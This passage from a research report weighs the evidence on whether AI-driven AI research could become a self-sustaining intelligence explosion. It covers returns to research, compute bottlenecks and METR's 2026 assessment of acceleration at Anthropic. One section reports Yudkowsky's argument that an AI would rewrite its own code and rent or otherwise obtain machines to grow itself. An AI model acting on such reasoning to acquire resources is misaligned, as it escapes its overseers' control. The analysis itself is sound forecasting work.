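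The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because AI efficiency grew barely faster than the number of staff at the leading companies. This figure combines four sources that disagree greatly. The fall in the price of running models, corrected for cheaper hardware, would by itself give a return of about 1.4. The gains that don't depend on scale, only 2.6-fold over 11 years, would give about 0.1.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker channel in 80% of the simulations. The fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced no explosions, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did.

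The model assumes that people always do some of the research, so it can't describe the full automation that Forethought studied. It also treats AI work that surpasses any person's as merely more efficient, and it leaves out compute for experiments.

### Feedback through money

These estimates all leave out the effects of the money that better AI earns. Cunningham and colleagues summarize a 2026 framework by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek that includes them. More capable AI raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. More money also buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. The strengths of these loops add to that of the software loop, so acceleration can sustain itself even if the software loop is too weak to sustain it alone. One of the loops works without better algorithms, because selling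 AI services can pay for more training chips.

The software loop contributes 0.56, so the other loops must contribute 0.44 for the total to reach 1. If the money available for chips rose by about 7% for each point on the capabilities index, the loop through training chips would contribute about 0.45 (0.07 × 6.5), which would be enough on its own. This assumes that chips grow in proportion to the money available for them.

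A response that strong looks far off for the whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The loop could be much stronger within an AI company, since these companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But investors still provide most of the money AI companies spend, so the loop depends partly on how much new capabilities impress investors. This loop is also slower than the software loop because factories must make the extra chips.

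### Where the authors disagree

The estimates differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the supply of researchers. If researchers were the only input, e × c would equal one, and Cunningham and colleagues' condition would reduce to r > 1. Their value for r is 1, Tadepalli's value for efficiency is 1.07, and Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2, all well within one another's margins of error. Cunningham and colleagues find no self-sustaining acceleration mainly because they describe research that AI has only partly taken over.

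The deeper disagreement is about how to count gains in capability. Davidson and Houlden treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of copies, which doubles their estimate of r. Tadepalli treats capability as a separate requirement, so a large gain in capability can't make up for slow growth in efficiency. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling is a mistake, and without it the rest of Davidson and Houlden's calculation implies that progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

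In August 2026, Ord questioned how much such measurements can show. Returns measured over a limited period can't show whether growth will reach infinity at a finite date, because that depends on the whole future curve. Monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30% and continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity on any date. He counts returns above one as some evidence for an explosion, but also wants companies to report their "generation time", the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor.

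In Ord's model, how long each round of improvement takes matters more than how much it adds. If the nth round takes 1/n years, ability never becomes infinite in finite time, however much each round adds, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, ability does, even if the nth round adds only 1/n. Eth and Davidson thought training runs could keep getting shorter. For example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. Even if rounds stop getting shorter, as Ord expects, progress could be dangerously fast, since a steady ten times the human pace would bring a decade of advances every year.

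The most useful measurement would be how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the leading companies. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Knowing the rate could also reverse Cunningham and colleagues' result. Outsiders can't measure it well, because since 2024 companies have published little about the compute used to train models. Even with an exact figure, researchers would need a matching one for the growth of research effort, including the AI researchers that companies now run, and they still wouldn't know e. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial to measure the effect of extra capability on productivity, for example by giving some researchers a newer model than others.

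## Can better research make up for scarce computing power?

An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works, and training takes chips. If AI supplied millions of brilliant researchers but the stock of chips stayed the same, they might soon have far more good ideas than they could test. The supply of chips would then limit progress, and the software loop would stall. Tom Davidson considered this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but he still thought one was possible.

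### Software first, chip factories last

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than better hardware, partly because an AI can reinvest the gains sooner. If an AI can earn a 0.1% return every hour and reinvest it, its investment grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns 100-fold at the end of the year. An AI should therefore rewrite its own code first, rent or otherwise obtain existing machines next, and build chip factories only if everything else has stalled.

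He thought hardware was useful, since each improvement in an algorithm is worth more on a larger machine. He worried that someone might set off an intelligence explosion by running a promising design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power.

Because discoveries build on one another, he also cared about how many steps a mind can take in sequence. The longest conversation people could have held in 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, is about a trillion remarks long. A 2013 processor could carry out a hundred times as many sequential steps in a day, though each step is far simpler than a remark.

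Yudkowsky considered the objection that the first advanced AI might already need a large share of the world's computers, which would make it hard to speed up. He replied that such an AI would probably have poor algorithms, and so more to gain from improving them, but he was unsure about this. He accepted that slow instruments might also hold an AI back, but he thought it could learn a great deal from existing data, and that the delays would seem long mainly to the AI itself. If it thought fast enough, four days of waiting for a delivery of proteins could feel like 20,000 years.

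In AI research, however, the main instrument is the computer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. An AI that thinks faster still has to wait for a training run to finish, and if it runs on the same chips as its experiments, it leaves fewer chips for them.

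### How well can researchers replace chips?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another, based on how much companies change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, companies looking for the cheapest way to do the same research will use four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0.5, they will use about 1.4 times as much. If σ is zero, the mix won't change, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

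The table shows how much faster research would go if the number of researchers rose while the stock of chips stayed the same. It assumes that σ is constant and that, at the start, a 1% increase in either input speeds up research by the same amount.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
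| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is below one, there is always a ceiling on how much additional researchers can speed up software progress, but it can be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives the example of σ = 0.83, where unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress about 30-fold.

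But software progress would not accelerate forever. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that with σ below one, it can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

A runaway is much harder even at σ = 1, where fixed compute puts no ceiling on research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort at a company like OpenAI. Doubling the number of researchers would therefore raise total effort by only 26%, and r would have to exceed three, instead of one, for a runaway. Their figures for OpenAI imply an r of about 0.96 before adjusting for compute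 and 0.32 after.

Davidson and Houlden had made a much smaller correction for the same problem, lowering r from 4 to 3. If they had divided r by three instead and kept the rest of their calculation the same, they would have ended with about 0.25 rather than 1.2. So the treatment of compute affects the result at least as much as the doubling for more capable models.

### Two answers from the same data

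Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ from AI companies' use of staff and compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each one, they estimated staff numbers, average pay, the rental price of the chips the company probably used, and the compute that went into the company's models. They looked at how compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute. On logarithmic scales, the slope of that relationship is σ.

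The slope, which estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ), was 2.58, making researchers and compute strong substitutes. But this version assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful for research in every year. A second version instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

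The results differ because compute got cheaper while experiments on the largest models got more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs ten times as much. AI companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute during this period. If the relevant input is compute, they bought more of it as it got cheaper, as one would expect if compute is a good substitute for staff. If the relevant input is large experiments, they spent more on these even as the price rose, which suggests they could not do without them.

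Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, a problem they acknowledge. It also means that when the second version holds training compute fixed, compute per employee changes only with the number of employees, so the estimate near zero reflects hiring more than experiments.

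The high estimate is also fragile. It fell to 1.49 when the data were limited to 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of compute was calculated differently. The paper describes its checks as giving similar results throughout, but the drop to 0.89 crosses the threshold.

Better software might also relieve the shortage directly. If it halves the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. This helps if researchers can keep testing ideas on models of a fixed ability. But if they always have to test on models close to the best available, each experiment will keep taking up the same share of the chips.

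### Improvements that need scale

AI developers may need a lot of compute to benefit from better algorithms as well as to find them. By one earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

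Researchers trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and removed or replaced one modern feature at a time. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the features tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

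The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a modest standard of performance to 29-fold at a stricter one. The features added to Transformers after 2017 showed no such growth. Extending these trends to the scale of notable models in 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
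| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |

The first two both yield larger gains at larger scales, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a small model trained with 10^16 operations, progress over the period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's Law over ten years.

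This makes it harder to measure the returns to research. Suppose a company has no new ideas and trains the same design with more compute every year. Its algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two widens with scale, but they don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. If an estimate of r includes the 63%, it treats gains from buying chips as gains from research, and those gains would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing.

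Discoveries could also slow down, because an idea that works only at large scale may look useless in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues list training and experimental compute among the bottlenecks that could weaken the feedback loop. In their three-factor condition, a shortage of compute for experiments would make research effort respond less to more capable AI.

But Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that their LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, while their conclusions concern models trained with at least 100,000 times as many. It also notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs catch up.

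Even if the extrapolation is right, new designs would still be useful with a fixed stock of chips. Today's stock is enormous by the standards of 2017, so another invention like the Transformer could bring a large gain immediately. But the advantages of older designs would stop growing automatically, so AI researchers would have to sustain the loop with new discoveries.

### Training again from scratch

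Most new training methods are useful only once a company has trained a new model with them, which takes about three months for a leading model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this slows acceleration. Its median assumption is that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company can halve training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to shorten training instead of improving the model. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

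That calculation assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as AI takes over the research. If full automation arrived suddenly, while runs still took 100 days, the delay would be much longer. In one of Forethought's simple models, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16, or to 10 if the first run takes 30 days. The models leave out improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts and tools. On this evidence, retraining makes the fastest scenarios unlikely but doesn't stop the acceleration.

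### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

If researchers can learn as much from an experiment that uses a thousandth of the compute, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this speeds up research but doesn't remove the bottleneck, because an unlimited supply of researchers would eventually use up the capacity for small experiments too. To keep the loop going, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

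Some historical evidence suggests that research labor can substitute for compute. A commenter on Davidson's post estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, and the labor devoted to leading AI research perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, labor should have become a severe bottleneck and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their money on compute, but that share did not shrink. Davidson agreed that this is strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute. He thought it was much weaker evidence against a low σ for large experiments, because he guessed that the number of large experiments companies could run had, if anything, fallen slightly.

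The commenter also imagined a company that has OpenAI's chips but is staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly, and whose best researchers are no better than OpenAI's median researcher. The commenter argued that this company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI, and that it would then be odd if the benefits of faster and better thinking ran out at exactly the human level. Davidson replied that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, while real researchers keep asking for more chips.

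The table's formula shows that both can be right. With σ at 0.5, a tenth of the labor makes research 5.5 times slower, but ten times the labor makes it only 1.8 times faster. So the aliens' slow progress doesn't show that superhuman researchers would be fast. Still, Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the bottleneck, since even the aliens could put extra chips to some use, such as searching through many designs automatically.

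A shortage of chips could also slow algorithmic progress more once research is automated, because the AI researchers would need chips to run. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* includes a guess that cutting compute to a fifth would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about two with human researchers, but by a factor of 3.5 once AI does all the research.

### Testing the bottleneck

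Ho and Whitfill think existing data can't settle much more of this dispute, so they propose experiments. One is to give researchers compute budgets of random sizes and count the improvements each finds. If those with a tenth of the usual budget found nearly as many, scarce chips would be a minor obstacle. Another is to test how well improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, though only a few companies could afford to do this at the largest scale. They also want to know how much progress comes from better training data, which they think could make a software explosion less likely.

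Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this last kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models by combining published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same period. At 10^19 operations, better data had reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold.

These models used less than a thousandth of the compute of the 2023 models in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that many design improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible. They also quote the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's more hopeful interpretation that automated researchers could test many such changes to data by trial and error. If small tests are enough, progress on data could speed up a lot without more chips. But most of the data collections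 were selected from the same archive of web pages, so further selection will eventually stop producing gains.

Nobody seems to have published a trial that assigns compute budgets at random, though Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ. A trial with human researchers would not settle whether much more capable researchers could manage with fewer or smaller experiments.

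## Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

The best direct evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic. In the autumn of 2026, staff of the evaluator METR examined its internal records. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and they thought AI probably explained most of the speedup. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

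### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR could place these on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access.

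METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing the points gained per year before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
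| METR's overall judgment | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

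METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it was much less sure what had. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

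Most of AI's contribution came from helping people. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but that researchers described "signs of life". They also write that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. This is some evidence against a severe compute bottleneck at the present pace, though a shortage could appear if research went ten times as fast.

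The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) also lists detailed estimates of AI's contribution. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but algorithmic progress is what outsiders most need to know to estimate returns. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

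Anthropic had given a slightly lower figure in August, when it said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The small difference between 1.97 and two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

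### Why staff report much larger gains

Anthropic's other figures are far higher than two. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added. In March, the median answer among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, staff voting in informal polls on the company's chat system put the gain at about 12 times on average.

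These numbers are compatible with METR's estimate because they measure different things. Lines of code measure how much code people produce, which is one input to research. Self-reports reflect how much work a person gets done. The benchmark trend measures how fast the resulting models improve, so it also reflects failed experiments and time spent waiting for training runs.

Favaro and Clark say that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated the effect on researchers' total output. If they spent half their time coding before AI and the rest of their work got no faster, a standard economic model puts the gain at a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. If eight times as many lines were worth only four times as much, the gain would be a factor of 4^0.5,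 or 2.

The self-reported fourfold gain is harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one strong reading, in which Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely. Someone who answers "four times" may be thinking only of the tasks that AI does well.

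People also use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic did not save four years of work if nobody would otherwise have done it. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced in its own survey of technical workers. It considers such surveys cheap and useful but flawed, mainly because respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

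The errors don't always exaggerate AI's contribution. In February, Anthropic based its argument that its models were not close to automating research partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed and the summary counted a missing answer as a "no".

A randomized trial should measure the benefits of AI more reliably than asking people. METR ran one in which software developers listed their tasks in advance and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. By early 2026 the trial had become difficult to run, METR (2026) explains, because more developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. If those who refuse are the ones who gain the most from AI, the trial will underestimate its benefits.

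OpenAI's public figures are mostly about how much AI it uses. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI wrote that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. The share of its research compute spent on running coding models rose 100-fold, but that share must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI expects running the models to be a good use of its chips, but not how much faster its research goes.

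### How much help does it take to double the pace?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) sets out two steps by which a large gain for each researcher can shrink to a doubling of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If algorithms supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

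The second step accounts for the compute that experiments need. If compute stays fixed and matters as much as labor, progress rises with the square root of labor, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra guessed that the present figure might be about ten, because researchers have used up some of the easier ideas. That is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the match depends on assuming that compute and labor matter equally. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for a company like OpenAI, the same calculation gives eight to 27 times as much labor.

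She also points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to sustain a faster pace. Suppose that research effort normally triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and that this sustains the normal rate of algorithmic progress. To sustain twice that rate, effort eventually has to grow ninefold a year. New staff and chips would supply a factor of three, so AI would have to supply another factor of three every year.

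### The case for doubt

Some of the acceleration may come from a better way of training models. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. People could have caused such an acceleration without AI's help. Reasoning models explain METR's result less well, because METR's earlier period already included the first of them.

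Averages across companies can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it had grown.

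The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that this will become a runaway process. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) applies the model of Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate is 0.56, which would need to rise only 1.8-fold to reach the threshold of one. Naam argues that impressive gains in AI bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. Like Cotra, he thinks that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

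If Naam is right, the strength of the loop, k, is between 0.1 and 0.2. By the formula 1/(1 − k), steady feedback that weak would make progress only 11% to 25% faster than with no feedback. That is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate, unless the doubling is a temporary burst or AI's share is much smaller than METR thinks. Part of Naam's case was that nobody could yet see signs of acceleration, but he published his essay in September, six weeks before METR's assessment, and that part now looks weaker.

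Arguments from fitted curves also depend on the choice of scale. Favaro and Clark give METR's time horizons for three Claude models: about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The yearly gain rose from 86 minutes to 630, which looks like rapid acceleration, but the number of doublings per year fell from 4.5 to three, which looks like a slowdown. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Favaro and Clark report that over a longer period the doubling time fell from seven months to four. But anyone who claims diminishing or increasing returns has to explain why their scale is the one that matters for further research.

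METR's scale partly addresses this. The original Epoch index rises by about the same number of points each time training compute doubles, so gaining points 1.9 times as fast roughly means that Anthropic's models gain the equivalent of 1.9 times as many doublings each year. Doublings of compute are a sensible unit for studying returns if the benchmarks still measure the abilities that research needs. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and they are weakest on open-ended work.

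### Picking the low apples

AI agents could also speed up research only temporarily. In Tom Cunningham and Shetty's "apple-picking" model, agents make the easy improvements and then run out of ones they can find. Suppose a training program allows 100 useful changes, and today's agents can find 40 of them. The agents might find all 40 in a week, where people would have taken a year. Anyone measuring progress that week would see an enormous acceleration, but running the same agents for another week would add nothing.

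One of Anthropic's tests could show this pattern. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Favaro and Clark caution against expecting similar gains in real training, because the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The test shows that newer models find improvements that older ones could not. A stall can therefore end when a better model arrives, but the gains compound only if the improvements help people or AI build that better model.

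Researchers can find out where agents stall by comparing how performance rises with spending for agents and for people. If agents lead on small budgets but trail on large ones, they have run out of easy gains. METR's *Notes* describe Cunningham's survey of such measures and a study that separates human from agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest suits this purpose because its goal stays fixed and anyone can see the improvements. But it uses a small model and a well-defined target, so success there may not carry over to training leading models.

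Harder discoveries may require judgment about what to try. Favaro and Clark report on 129 research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. Shown only the work up to that point, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the person had in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In another 127 cases where the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. In a separate experiment, agents working on an open problem in AI safety closed 97% of the gap between a weak and a strong result, whereas two people closed 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

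### Does a doubling mean that returns are growing?

Faster progress does not show that each gain leads to a larger one. If AI gave researchers a single large boost and its help then stopped improving, progress would jump and then slow as the remaining ideas got harder. In the growth law with λ and β both equal to one and research effort otherwise tripling every year, a boost that doubled the rate of algorithmic progress would leave it at only 1.2 times the old rate after a year. Brinsa reports that METR, in light of the newest unreleased models, found a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. This is evidence against the speedup fading quickly, though the published data cover only one year.

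Feedback with a constant strength of 0.5 can permanently double the pace of progress but can't sustain itself. If algorithms are improving 2.5 to three times as fast, as in Cotra's first step, the strength would be about 0.6 to 0.67, still well below the self-sustaining threshold of one.

But the strength of the feedback could change, and going from a twofold to a tenfold pace takes a smaller increase in strength than going from no feedback to a twofold pace. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's published comparison can't show whether it compounds, because it contains only one rate of progress before October 2025 and one after. For the acceleration to compound, the second rate would have to keep rising as the models get better, without a matching increase in staff or chips.

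Anthropic has already met one obstacle to this, as human code review became a bottleneck when Claude began writing more code. Employees also now have more ideas for projects than the company can pursue. Claude has begun to review code too, and Anthropic found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service. The feedback should keep getting stronger if AI takes over each new bottleneck as quickly as it appears, but speeding up other work will help less and less if choosing research directions remains slow human work.
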